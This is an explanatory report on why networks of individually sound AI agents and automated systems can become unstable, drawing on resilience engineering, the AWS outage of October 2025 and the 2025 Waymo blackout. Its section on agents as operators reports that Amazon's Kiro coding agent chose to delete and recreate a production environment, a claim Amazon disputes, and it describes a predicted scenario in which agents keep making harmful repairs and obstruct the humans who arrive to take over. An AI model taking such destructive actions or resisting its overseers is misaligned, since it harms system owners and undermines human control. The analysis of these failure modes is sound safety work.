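# Resilience engineering for networks of interacting AI agents

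## Why a network of sound agents can be unstable

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety science that studies how complex systems, and the people who run them, keep working when something happens that nobody planned for. Researchers developed it by studying aviation, anaesthesia, power plants, railways and military operations, and some later turned to software operations. Networks of AI agents are a newer subject. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as calling a tool, changing a setting or messaging another agent. These agents increasingly depend on the same services. A service network is the set of services, agents, people and infrastructure that depend on one another to deliver a result to users.

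Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent for a hotel room. The booking agent asks the hotel's inventory agent to hold one, then asks a payment agent to charge the traveller's card. All three agents run on the same cloud platform, which is running slowly that evening. After ten seconds without an answer from the payment agent, the booking agent sends the request again in case the first was lost. The inventory agent releases the room after a minute because nobody has paid for it, and another guest books it. The payment agent works through its queue and charges the card once for each request. Resending unanswered requests and releasing unpaid rooms are both sensible rules, and every agent has done what its designers specified, but the traveller has paid twice for a room that another guest now holds.

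### Reliability, robustness, resilience and stability

Engineers have separate words for the qualities at issue here, although they do not always use them consistently.

| Property | Meaning | In the booking network |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that a component does what its designers specified | The payment agent charges the requested amount 999 times in 1,000 |
| Robustness | The ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw | A second payment provider takes over when the first goes offline |
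| Resilience | The ability to keep essential functions going, recover and adapt when disturbances exceed what the designers foresaw | Hotel staff find another way to take bookings during an outage that no plan covers |
| Stability | The tendency of disturbances to die out or stay bounded rather than grow | A burst of repeated requests subsides within minutes |

A system can be unsafe even when every component is highly reliable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise earlier safety researchers for confusing reliability with safety. They point out that employees can compromise safety while doing their jobs very reliably in pursuit of production targets, and that accidents can come from working parts that interact in an unsafe way, as in the traveller's case.

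Writers on AI agents sometimes use "stability" and "resilience" interchangeably. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines "multi-agent stability" as a system's resilience against failures that arise from interaction. Ecologists have good reasons to distinguish the two terms.

### From forests to safety science

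Hollnagel, in *Resilience Engineering*, traces the word "resilience" to an explanation of why some kinds of wood can take a sudden heavy load without breaking. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, applied the word to ecosystems. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and resilience as its ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships between its populations.

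One of Holling's examples is the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks the fir forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare between outbreaks. When several unusually dry years coincide with a mature forest, it multiplies beyond the control of its predators, destroys much of the mature fir, and then collapses in number. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between outbreaks, and an outbreak reverses the advantage, so the swings preserve the mixture of trees. Holling called this forest highly unstable and, because of that instability, enormously resilient. (His definition of stability is stricter than the one in the table, since he counted wide swings as instability even when they stay within limits.) He found the opposite in mild climates, where insect populations vary little but cope badly with a rare extreme. A service that has run smoothly for years may likewise have little capacity to absorb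 a shock.

Holling's review also covers delay and barriers, both of which matter for machines. In models where the number of attacking predators depends on the previous generation, there are too many predators when prey are declining and too few when prey are recovering, so the swings widen until one species dies out. In an experiment with predatory mites and their prey, the swings grew when the animals could move freely, but both species persisted once the experimenters put up barriers. At most, this suggests that partitions that slow movement between parts of a software system can keep the whole system from failing.

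Safety researchers took up the word "resilience" after 2000. Fourteen of them met in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004 for the first symposium on resilience engineering, and Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson published the book *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* in 2006. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* gives a working definition of a resilient system as one that can adjust its functioning before, during or after a disturbance and so continue to perform as required. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience*, called the idea "hyper-popular" and sorted its various uses into four groups. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, treated resilience as an adaptive capacity to keep functioning when challenged, which he named graceful extensibility, rather than as rebound or added robustness. On this view, testing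 a system against foreseen faults, however many, can assess only its robustness.

### Accidents that no component causes

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of how accidents can come from the structure of a system. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he sets out two conditions for such accidents: complex interactions and tight coupling.

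Interactions are complex when parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. In the booking network, the shared platform links the payment delay to the expiry of the room hold, although neither agent's instructions mention the other. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part of a network forces a change in another. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a page from a US health agency, stresses that a tightly coupled process must finish within a fixed period once it starts. The one-minute room hold is an example. If it had lasted a day, a clerk could have sorted out the double charge before anyone lost a room.

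Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought a system with both properties would eventually have them, whatever its operators did. Precautions may even make matters worse by adding complexity. His example was Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two conditions but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They write that his argument fails because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove hazards, simplify the system or loosen the coupling, and a thorough hazard analysis can rule out whole classes of accident in advance. In their example, air traffic control, designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Such measures sacrifice some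 function and efficiency, which is why designers so often choose tight coupling. Operators of agents face the same trade-off, since a faster booking usually means less slack.

### Two agents that each pass their test

Perrow's conditions are qualitative, but a small calculation can show what coupling does. Let the "error" of an agent be its excess load, meaning the number of waiting requests above the normal level. The booking agent clears half of its excess at each step, so its own response is 0.5. While it is congested, however, it sends extra status queries to the payment agent, 0.7 of them for each request of excess. The payment agent behaves in the same way towards the booking agent. With *x* for the booking agent's excess and *y* for the payment agent's, the rules are:

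next *x* = 0.5*x* + 0.7*y*

next *y* = 0.7*x* + 0.5*y*

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an engineer tests the booking agent alone, with a simulated partner that never becomes congested. An excess of 100 falls to 50, then 25, and is about 0.1 after ten steps. The payment agent passes the same test. The engineer then connects the two agents and gives each an excess of 100. At the next step, each agent retains 0.5 of its own excess and adds 0.7 of its partner's, for a total of 0.5 × 100 + 0.7 × 100 = 120.

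| Step | Either agent alone | Connected, both start at 100 (each agent) | Connected, only booking starts at 100 (booking / payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 / 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 120 | 50 / 70 |
| 2 | 25 | 144 | 74 / 70 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 173 | 86 / 87 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 249 | 124 / 124 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 619 | 310 / 310 |

The pair's matrix, [[0.5, 0.7], [0.7, 0.5]], explains the pattern. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a disturbance whose shape it leaves unchanged, and this matrix has two. A shared disturbance, equal in both agents, has the eigenvalue 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so it grows by 20% a step, or about sixfold in ten steps. An opposed disturbance, with one agent above its normal load and the other equally far below, has the eigenvalue 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so it changes sign and shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The largest absolute eigenvalue is called the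 spectral radius, and for a linear network it gives the long-run growth factor of a disturbance per step. Disturbances die out if the spectral radius is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

Almost every real disturbance contains some of the shared pattern. For example, an excess of 100 in the booking agent alone is the sum of a shared disturbance of 50 and an opposed one of 50. The opposed part soon vanishes, while the shared part keeps growing. At the first step, the booking agent's excess drops from 100 to 50, as it did in its solo test, so an engineer who watches only that agent sees a success even though 70 new requests have piled up at the payment agent. Testing either agent alone cannot reveal the problem, because the 0.7 has no effect without a partner to send anything back.

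Two such agents are stable only if the own response and the passed-on share add up to less than 1. Stability also depends on the number of agents. If each agent has an own response of 0.5 and passes 0.2 of its error to every other agent, three agents have a growth factor of 0.9 and four have a factor of 1.1. Adding the fourth agent therefore makes the group unstable, even though it is identical to the first three and they are unchanged. Stability depends on the topology as well, which is the pattern of which agents send information or work to which others, such as a chain, a star or a mesh. If the payment agent stops sending queries back, the pair becomes a chain with a spectral radius of 0.5. If both agents start with an excess of 100, the payment agent's excess then rises to 120, falls to 95 at the next step and dies away.

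Real networks are not linear. Queues fill up, requests expire and people step in, so a disturbance stops growing at some point. Holling warned that linear methods in ecology hold only near equilibrium. He cited Robert May's work on standard predator-prey models, in which the cases that linear analysis classes as unstable settle into a steady cycle. A growth factor of 1.2 means that a small disturbance will grow, but an operator cannot use it to predict how large the disturbance will become or whether the network will recover.

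### Five routes to failure

The system in the two-agent example fails through feedback, in which a disturbance has effects that make the disturbance worse. Sometimes the loop continues after its trigger has gone, and engineers call the resulting outage a metastable failure. In the example, the repeated requests alone may keep the payment agent overloaded even after the platform is fast again.

A unit is saturated when demand has used up its capacity to respond. This can happen to machines and to people, such as the three staff who handle every disputed charge.

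Errors can also spread. If the inventory agent reports a room that does not exist, the booking agent sells it and the payment agent charges for it, because each treats the previous agent's output as fact. A cascade is a failure or error that travels from one part of a network to others through their dependencies. A common shock is a single event that hits many agents at once because they share a model, a tool, a data source or infrastructure, so it does not need to travel between them. For example, a fault in the cloud platform would stop all three agents at the same time.

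The last route to instability is conflicting goals. A booking agent that must find the cheapest room may hold five rooms while it compares prices, and an inventory agent that must fill the hotel may respond by shortening every hold. Both agents follow their instructions correctly, but together they make it harder to book a room.

Existing threat lists largely overlap with these five routes. Casper and colleagues advise developers to model error transmission, accumulation of errors, correlation through shared components and feedback loops, and they report that the Chinese standards committee TC260 also lists conflict deadlock and resource overload. These lists don't estimate how often each threat occurs. Conventional automation can fail by all five routes, even without a language model. Engineers have general tools against such failures, including fault injection, which means deliberately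 causing failures to measure how a system responds, and circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically cut off a failing connection or activity so that the failure does not spread.

### Would better agents be enough?

Researchers disagree about how much of this instability would disappear if each agent were better. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025), a position paper from IBM Research, argues that AI developers focus too much on the capabilities of individual models and so underestimate both what agents can do together and the risks they create.

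On one account, a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat does not qualify because it cannot adapt, while a language model has some functional agency and a human has much more. A collection of agents, people and tools can have more than any of its members, because the members exchange information and act on a common environment. Delegation is the clearest example. When one agent splits a task and sets a goal for another, the pair has some freedom to choose goals, although each agent alone could only choose the means to a goal it had received. The longer the chain of delegation, the less the original human instruction determines the goals in the middle. Many low-risk automated decisions may also add up to a larger risk.

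This supports the general claim that a whole can differ from its parts, but it gives less support to claims about stability. The paper is mostly about how new capabilities might emerge. It borrows its mechanisms from psychology, neuroscience and biology, and it offers no experiment and no criterion for when a network becomes unstable. Miehling and colleagues also say that the emergence they describe is not automatic and that a systems theory would not bring immediate solutions.

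They present the opposing view mainly as a habit of the field, but there are serious arguments for it. They trace many failures of current agents to weaknesses of single models, such as poor causal reasoning and overconfidence. Models have advanced since that list was made in early 2025, and fixing each weakness removes a source of disturbances. The two-agent example also supports this view, up to a limit. If a better booking agent and a better payment agent each cut their own response from 0.5 to 0.2, the growth factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9 and the pair becomes stable. An agent that checks incoming messages before acting on them might also lower the 0.7 response to the other agent. A network is also not always more fragile than one agent. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that teams of language-model agents keep working under random agent failures much better than a single agent does, and that this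 resilience increases with the number of agents and of links between them. However, spare agents help most against random failures, and extra links give less protection when the fault is a plausible false message or a model that every agent shares.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, holds that resilience depends on topology rather than individual accuracy. It cites a study in which teams sharing one common pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised teams absorbed local errors. This is too strong as a general rule, since an agent's own response and the share it passes on count equally in the earlier example. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a workshop of 30 experts held in March 2026. Drawing on expert judgement rather than measurement,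 they write that even a well-designed agent may fail, and that it may behave differently when chained to other agents than it did in isolation, so plans for containment must consider the network around it.

The disagreement is about whether a developer can know the passed-on share in advance. The share depends not only on the agent but also on which partners it has, how many there are and how busy they are, and these can change after a test even if the agent does not. If the share depended on the agent alone, a good enough solo test would find it and better agents would remove most of the problem. Casper and colleagues therefore tell deployers to test agents together even when each has passed its own evaluation, though they concede that practices for multi-agent systems are still being researched.

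## The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, many services in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed and took more than fourteen hours to recover. The programs involved were conventional automation, which follows fixed rules and contains no language model, so no AI agent played a part. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) nonetheless uses the outage as a benchmark for networks of software agents, because a breakdown in one unit took critical services away from many users who seemed unconnected to that unit. The outage also affected owners of internet-connected mattresses, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

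### How two workers emptied an address record

The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that both customers and other AWS services rely on. Before connecting to DynamoDB, a program looks up its network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The database sits behind a large and changing fleet of load balancers, which share incoming traffic among servers, so AWS uses automation to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date.

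AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* describes two components. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan for which ones should receive traffic. The DNS Enactor applies the plan. For resilience, AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate zones. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the addresses one by one and retries any that another Enactor is updating.

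Shortly before 11:48 PM Pacific time, two of the Enactors (here A and B) got in each other's way:

1. Enactor A passed its check and began to apply a plan, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans. Enactor B took one of these and quickly applied it to every address.
3. Enactor B then began its clean-up, which deletes plans many generations older than the one it has just applied.
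4. At the same moment, Enactor A reached DynamoDB's regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then and did not stop it.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the active one, and every address in the record disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

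AWS calls the fault behind the outage a latent defect, and a second check at the moment of writing would have caught the old plan. But an engineer who tested one Enactor alone would not have found the defect, because it appears only when a second, faster Enactor is running. *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), a SiliconANGLE opinion piece by an executive of the network company Cisco, is therefore only partly right to say that both systems worked correctly and that the failure lay entirely in the timing between them. AWS had added the other Enactors as a precaution, so the case also supports Charles Perrow's point that precautions can add complexity.

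Woods lists outages at Azure and Cloudflare among those that followed the AWS outage within about a month. At Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, an automated system correctly blocked faulty metadata, but the clean-up then triggered a dormant bug in another component. At Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic, a permissions change led to duplicate query results, which made a configuration file too large for the proxy software to accept.

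### Why the repair did not end the outage

Engineers traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 AM and restored all the records by 2:25 AM. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40 AM, but AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM, almost twelve hours after the repair.

The first reason lay in EC2, the service through which AWS rents out virtual servers. Its management software holds a lease on every physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases began to lapse during the DNS failure. Virtual servers already running kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added work to the queue, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

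Engineers had no recovery procedure for this failure. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 AM they began to limit incoming work and restart selected management hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

The recovery then overloaded Network Manager, the program that sends each new server its network settings. It had hours of delayed updates to process, and the delays became noticeable at 6:21 AM and lasted until 10:36 AM. During that time, EC2 could start servers, but they had no working connection until their settings arrived.

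The same delay affected load balancers. Their health-checking system put new servers into service before the settings had arrived, so checks failed on healthy equipment. The system removed equipment when a check failed and restored it when a later check succeeded. This switching increased the load on the health-checking system and slowed it down. Its late results triggered an automatic rule that moved traffic away from whole zones, taking usable capacity out of service. Engineers turned the rule off at 9:36 AM, which ended the connection errors, and turned it on again at 2:09 PM.

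A smaller failure involved false information rather than load. AWS's support site moved to another region, as designed. It was also designed to bypass the account-data system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. A faulty component can be harder to isolate when it returns wrong data than when it stops responding.

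### Metastable failure

The leases show the pattern of a metastable failure, in which the system's own response to overload sustains the overload. Bronson and colleagues proposed a general framework for such failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from years of operating large systems. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because the problem is well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

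In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) reviewed hundreds of public incident reports to find out how often this happens. They identified 21 metastable failures and added a case from inside Twitter. By their count, such failures caused at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. The survey covers failures severe enough for a public report, and the researchers had to use their judgement where reports lacked detail, so it is weak evidence of how common the pattern is among all failures.

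Huang and colleagues distinguish a stable state, in which a system recovers from any temporary overload, from a vulnerable one, in which a large enough trigger can cause lasting failure. Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. For example, a database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache (a store of recent answers) handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle.

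The lease collapse fits the definition of a metastable failure, although AWS does not use the word "metastable" in its account, because the trigger ended at 2:25 AM and the collapse continued until engineers intervened. The health checks also created a feedback loop. Metastability explains only some of the twelve hours, however. Network Manager had a long backlog to work through, and for part of the morning new servers failed to start because requests were rejected under limits the engineers had set.

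### A service that cannot recover by itself

An example shows how the loop works. Its load and capacity come from a retry example by Huang and colleagues, and the other figures are invented or calculated from them. A service receives 700 requests a second and can process 1,000. If a client gets no answer in time, it retries up to three times, so one request can lead to four attempts. When attempts exceed capacity, the queue grows so long that many clients give up before the server reaches their attempts. The server processes those attempts anyway, but nobody uses the results, so its useful capacity falls from 1,000 to 400 attempts a second.

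Let *A* be the number of attempts a second and *f* the fraction that fail. Every request makes one attempt, a fraction *f* of them make a second, *f*² a third and *f*³ a fourth. During overload, only 400 attempts a second succeed. This gives two equations:

*A* = 700 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³)

*f* = 1 − 400/*A*

Their solution is *f* ≈ 0.81 and *A* ≈ 2,095. The service receives about 2,100 attempts a second, roughly twice what it can process, although users still make only 700 new requests a second. It serves 400 of these requests, and the other 300 fail four times each.

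Suppose a background task briefly cuts capacity from 1,000 to 600, below the normal load. The first column of figures shows what happens after the task ends and capacity returns to 1,000. A round is long enough for each request to go through its attempts, and the failure rate in one round determines how many attempts are made in the next. The last column starts from the worst point but assumes that overload wastes no work, so the server completes 1,000 useful attempts a second.

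| Round | Attempts a second, useful capacity falls to 400 | Attempts a second, useful capacity stays at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 (brief slowdown) | 2,095 |
| 1 | 1,184 | 1,357 |
| 2 | 1,673 | 945 |
| 3 | 1,947 | 700 |
| 4 | 2,049 | 700 |
| 5 | 2,082 | 700 |

Retries alone therefore do not keep this service overloaded. If it can complete 1,000 useful attempts a second and only 700 new requests arrive each second, it clears its backlog without intervention. It stays overloaded only when retries add attempts and some of its work is wasted. In the AWS outage, the system wasted work on lease attempts that timed out before they finished, and retries of those attempts added to the queue.

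The same equations give the load at which the service can recover from overload. It recovers when attempts fall to 1,000 a second. At that point 400 succeed, so *f* is 0.6 and each request makes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 2.176 attempts on average. Dividing 1,000 by 2.176 gives about 460 requests a second. The service runs well at 700 requests a second until a disturbance overloads it, and the load must then drop below about 460 before it recovers.

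Huang and colleagues offer a simpler and more cautious rule, which is to divide normal capacity by both the greatest possible growth in load and the greatest possible loss of capacity. Here that gives 1,000 ÷ (4 × 2.5), or 100 requests a second. Below that rate, recovery is certain even if both effects reach their maximum together. The true threshold of 460 is higher because some attempts still succeed during overload, and each success prevents further retries.

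As long as attempts stay below 1,000 a second, none fail and none lead to retries, so any small disturbance disappears at once. A linear analysis of the normal state, such as computing the spectral radius, would therefore make this service look very stable. The danger appears only when a disturbance is large enough to cause overload.

### Changing the outcome

Backoff means that clients wait longer before each retry, usually with some randomness so that they do not all return together. Suppose the slowdown lasts ten seconds and 300 requests a second fail, or 3,000 in all. If clients retry them all within five seconds, they add 600 attempts a second to the normal 700 and overload the service again. If the retries are spread over thirty seconds, they add 100 a second, and the total of 800 is within capacity. Backoff gives a short trigger time to pass, but it does not free a service that is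 already stuck, because clients still eventually make four attempts for each failing request.

Capping retries reduces the total. A cap of two raises the recovery threshold from 460 to 510 requests a second, and a cap of one raises it to 625. At 700 requests a second, even a single retry keeps the service stuck. With no retries the service recovers unaided, but requests that fail because of a brief glitch are not tried again.

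Load shedding reduces the 700 requests a second by refusing some before the server works on them. In the example, the service must refuse about 240 a second, roughly a third, and the refused clients must not retry. It can readmit everyone once it has recovered. Refusing only 150 would not help, because the remaining 550 would still produce about 1,440 attempts a second and the service would serve the same 400 as before. Huang and colleagues found that engineers used load shedding in more than half of their cases, but they warn that it is hard to know how much to cut without understanding the loop. In the Twitter case, a load test set off a failure, and the success rate stopped falling only after engineers had cut the load enough.

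A client-side circuit breaker counts failures and stops sending requests for a while when failures pass a limit, such as half of all attempts. In the stuck state 81% of attempts fail, so the breakers would open, attempts would drop from 2,095 a second to almost none, and the queue would empty. After a pause, the breakers would let a few test requests through and, if these succeeded, allow normal traffic again. During the pause, the 400 requests a second that had been succeeding would also fail. If clients saved up their requests for ten seconds and then released them together, 7,000 would arrive at once and the overload might return.

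Such rules can also do harm. AWS's load balancers cut off equipment that failed health checks, much as a circuit breaker does, and so removed healthy capacity. After the outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove this way. It also promised to limit incoming work based on queue length, which is a form of load shedding, and to add lease recovery tests to its existing scale tests.

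An operator could also keep the load below the threshold at all times. In the example, this would leave more than half of the capacity idle. Charapko (2024), in *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, rejects the general approach as sometimes impossible and otherwise wasteful. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) instead combine queueing models, simulations and emulated services to try to predict when a service is vulnerable. These methods need figures such as the 400 above, which an operator may not know before an overload.

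### AI agents as operators

Some engineers propose that AI agents should handle outages like this one. Boris Tane, who has founded a company on the idea, argues that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers, who respond to alarms at any hour. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, summarises Tane's proposal that agents sort the alerts, investigate and repair what they can. They would wake a person only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane doubts that most teams will do this, but thinks they should.

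Hochstein expects such agents to succeed in many cases. He treats operations work as a control problem, and a controller that must handle many different situations has to be complex, which makes it harder for people to understand. He fears an incident too difficult for the agents, in which they keep attempting repairs that make matters worse instead of calling for help. The people who arrive late would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, and might have to fight agents that were still acting. He cites the summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people do not expect. Those incidents do not show that agents handle outages badly, and Hochstein presents his scenario as a prediction.

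The October outage gives some support to both men. Engineers needed 50 minutes to trace the first failure to DNS, and an agent might have done so sooner. The lease collapse is less encouraging for the use of agents, because there was no procedure to follow and repeating a repair could have lengthened the queue. Conventional automation made a similar mistake in Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, which responded to expired credentials by requesting replacement servers. EC2 could not start the replacements, and customers' databases remained unusable while they waited. Engineers intervened at 6:45 AM to stop the backlog from growing, and operators finished restoring the databases at 4:05 AM the next day.

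Tane's plan depends on an agent recognising in time that it cannot solve the problem, and Hochstein's scenario begins when the agent fails to recognise this. Operators could reduce this dependence by setting a fixed limit, such as one attempted repair before the agent must stop and call a person. The limit would wake people more often and lose some of the benefit Tane expects.

Evidence from real outages is limited and disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, which was based on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. According to the newspaper, the agent had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers did not need a second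 person's approval.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company added mandatory peer review for production access. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon agent, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

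Amazon and the newspaper agree that an AI tool was involved and that its permissions were too broad. These facts fit both accounts, because broad permissions make a destructive action possible, but a human or AI operator still has to choose it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. The reports describe one agent with too much access, so they provide little evidence about networks of agents.

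Amazon's retail website provides a clearer case of an error that spread. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a longer series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, the tool acted as an adviser. It gave an engineer inaccurate advice drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer followed it without catching the error.

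The largest outages still have explanations other than AI agents. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* reports that in Microsoft's outage of November 2026, healthy servers failed their health checks and the load moved to other servers, which then struggled too. This closely resembles what happened with AWS's load balancers. Microsoft said that no AI agent had caused its outage, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*.

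Agents that use a cloud service can also affect its recovery. Eurasia Review warns that an agent may blindly repeat an unfinished task when its connection returns, and so place the same order twice. It recommends that people confirm what was completed before agents resume important actions. Repeated tasks add load as well. If each client in the earlier example is an agent that tries a task up to four times, and its software makes up to four attempts on each try, one request can lead to 16 attempts. The recovery threshold falls only from 460 to about 400 requests a second, but the stuck service now receives about 7,750 attempts a second instead of 2,100.

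## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

A rule that makes an agent stop and call a person works only if someone is free to answer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had such a rule in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left many of its cars stopped at intersections. A robotaxi counts as an AI agent here, although it acts by steering and braking rather than by sending messages or calling tools.

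### The evening of 20 December

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city on a Saturday, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

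Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, and over the day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At about 5 PM, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume and replies slowed. Cars that ask for confirmation wait for an answer, so some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

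During those eleven hours Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and that some of the cars may not have needed help. The total also counts each stop rather than each car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is nearly twice the number Waymo had in the area.

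### What others recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) draws on records compiled by the city's transport agency and emergency services. It lists 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 PM arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo was in its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. First responders moved cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

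Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive instead, according to a San Francisco Chronicle story carried in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). At 5:46 PM he told her that a car was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. She wrote at 8:24 PM that all the reported locations were clear. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended service.

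City staff keep these records to run emergency and transport services, and SFMTA concedes that they measure the cars' behavior poorly. Staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work, and the city often cannot separate the harm caused by stalled cars from that caused by the blackout. The records do establish that cars obstructed emergency vehicles and that the city could not reach the company.

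The explanation for why the cars stopped rests mainly on Waymo's own account. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributed the stalls to cars losing contact with their base. In its filing, Waymo mentions only the volume of requests. The company's logs could help identify the cause, because requests reach the staff and wait during an overload but never arrive when the connection is dead. The published figures fit both explanations, since a car would drive on after a late answer or a restored connection. Overload may have stopped cars on some streets and lost connections on others.

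### Eight hundred cars and twenty people

According to Waymo, the surge of confirmation requests overwhelmed its remote staff. Requesting confirmation is a safe rule for a single car, which loses perhaps a minute on an ordinary day. A test of one car at one dark signal would have shown the rule working. The staff can serve a large fleet because the cars usually send requests at different times, but a blackout makes them all send requests at once. A flaw in a model that every agent shares could also cause simultaneous requests.

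Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 800 cars and each asks for help once an hour on average. Its 20 remote workers can each handle one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total, so they are busy two-thirds of the time. A blackout then raises the rate to six requests an hour for each moving car. If every car kept moving, 4,800 requests would arrive each hour, four times as many as the workers can handle.

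However, cars send no new requests while they wait, so the backlog grows more slowly as it gets longer. About 380 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the number levels off at 600. The 200 cars still moving then make 200 × 6 = 1,200 requests an hour, which is exactly as many as the staff can answer. A new request has 600 others ahead of it, so it waits half an hour.

The table applies the same reasoning to other request rates and shows where the backlog settles. It uses averages and ignores the short queues that form by chance.

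| Requests per moving car per hour | 20 staff: cars waiting | 20 staff: wait | 40 staff: cars waiting | 40 staff: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| 2 | 200 | 10 minutes | 0 | none |
| 4 | 500 | 25 minutes | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 6 | 600 | 30 minutes | 400 | 10 minutes |

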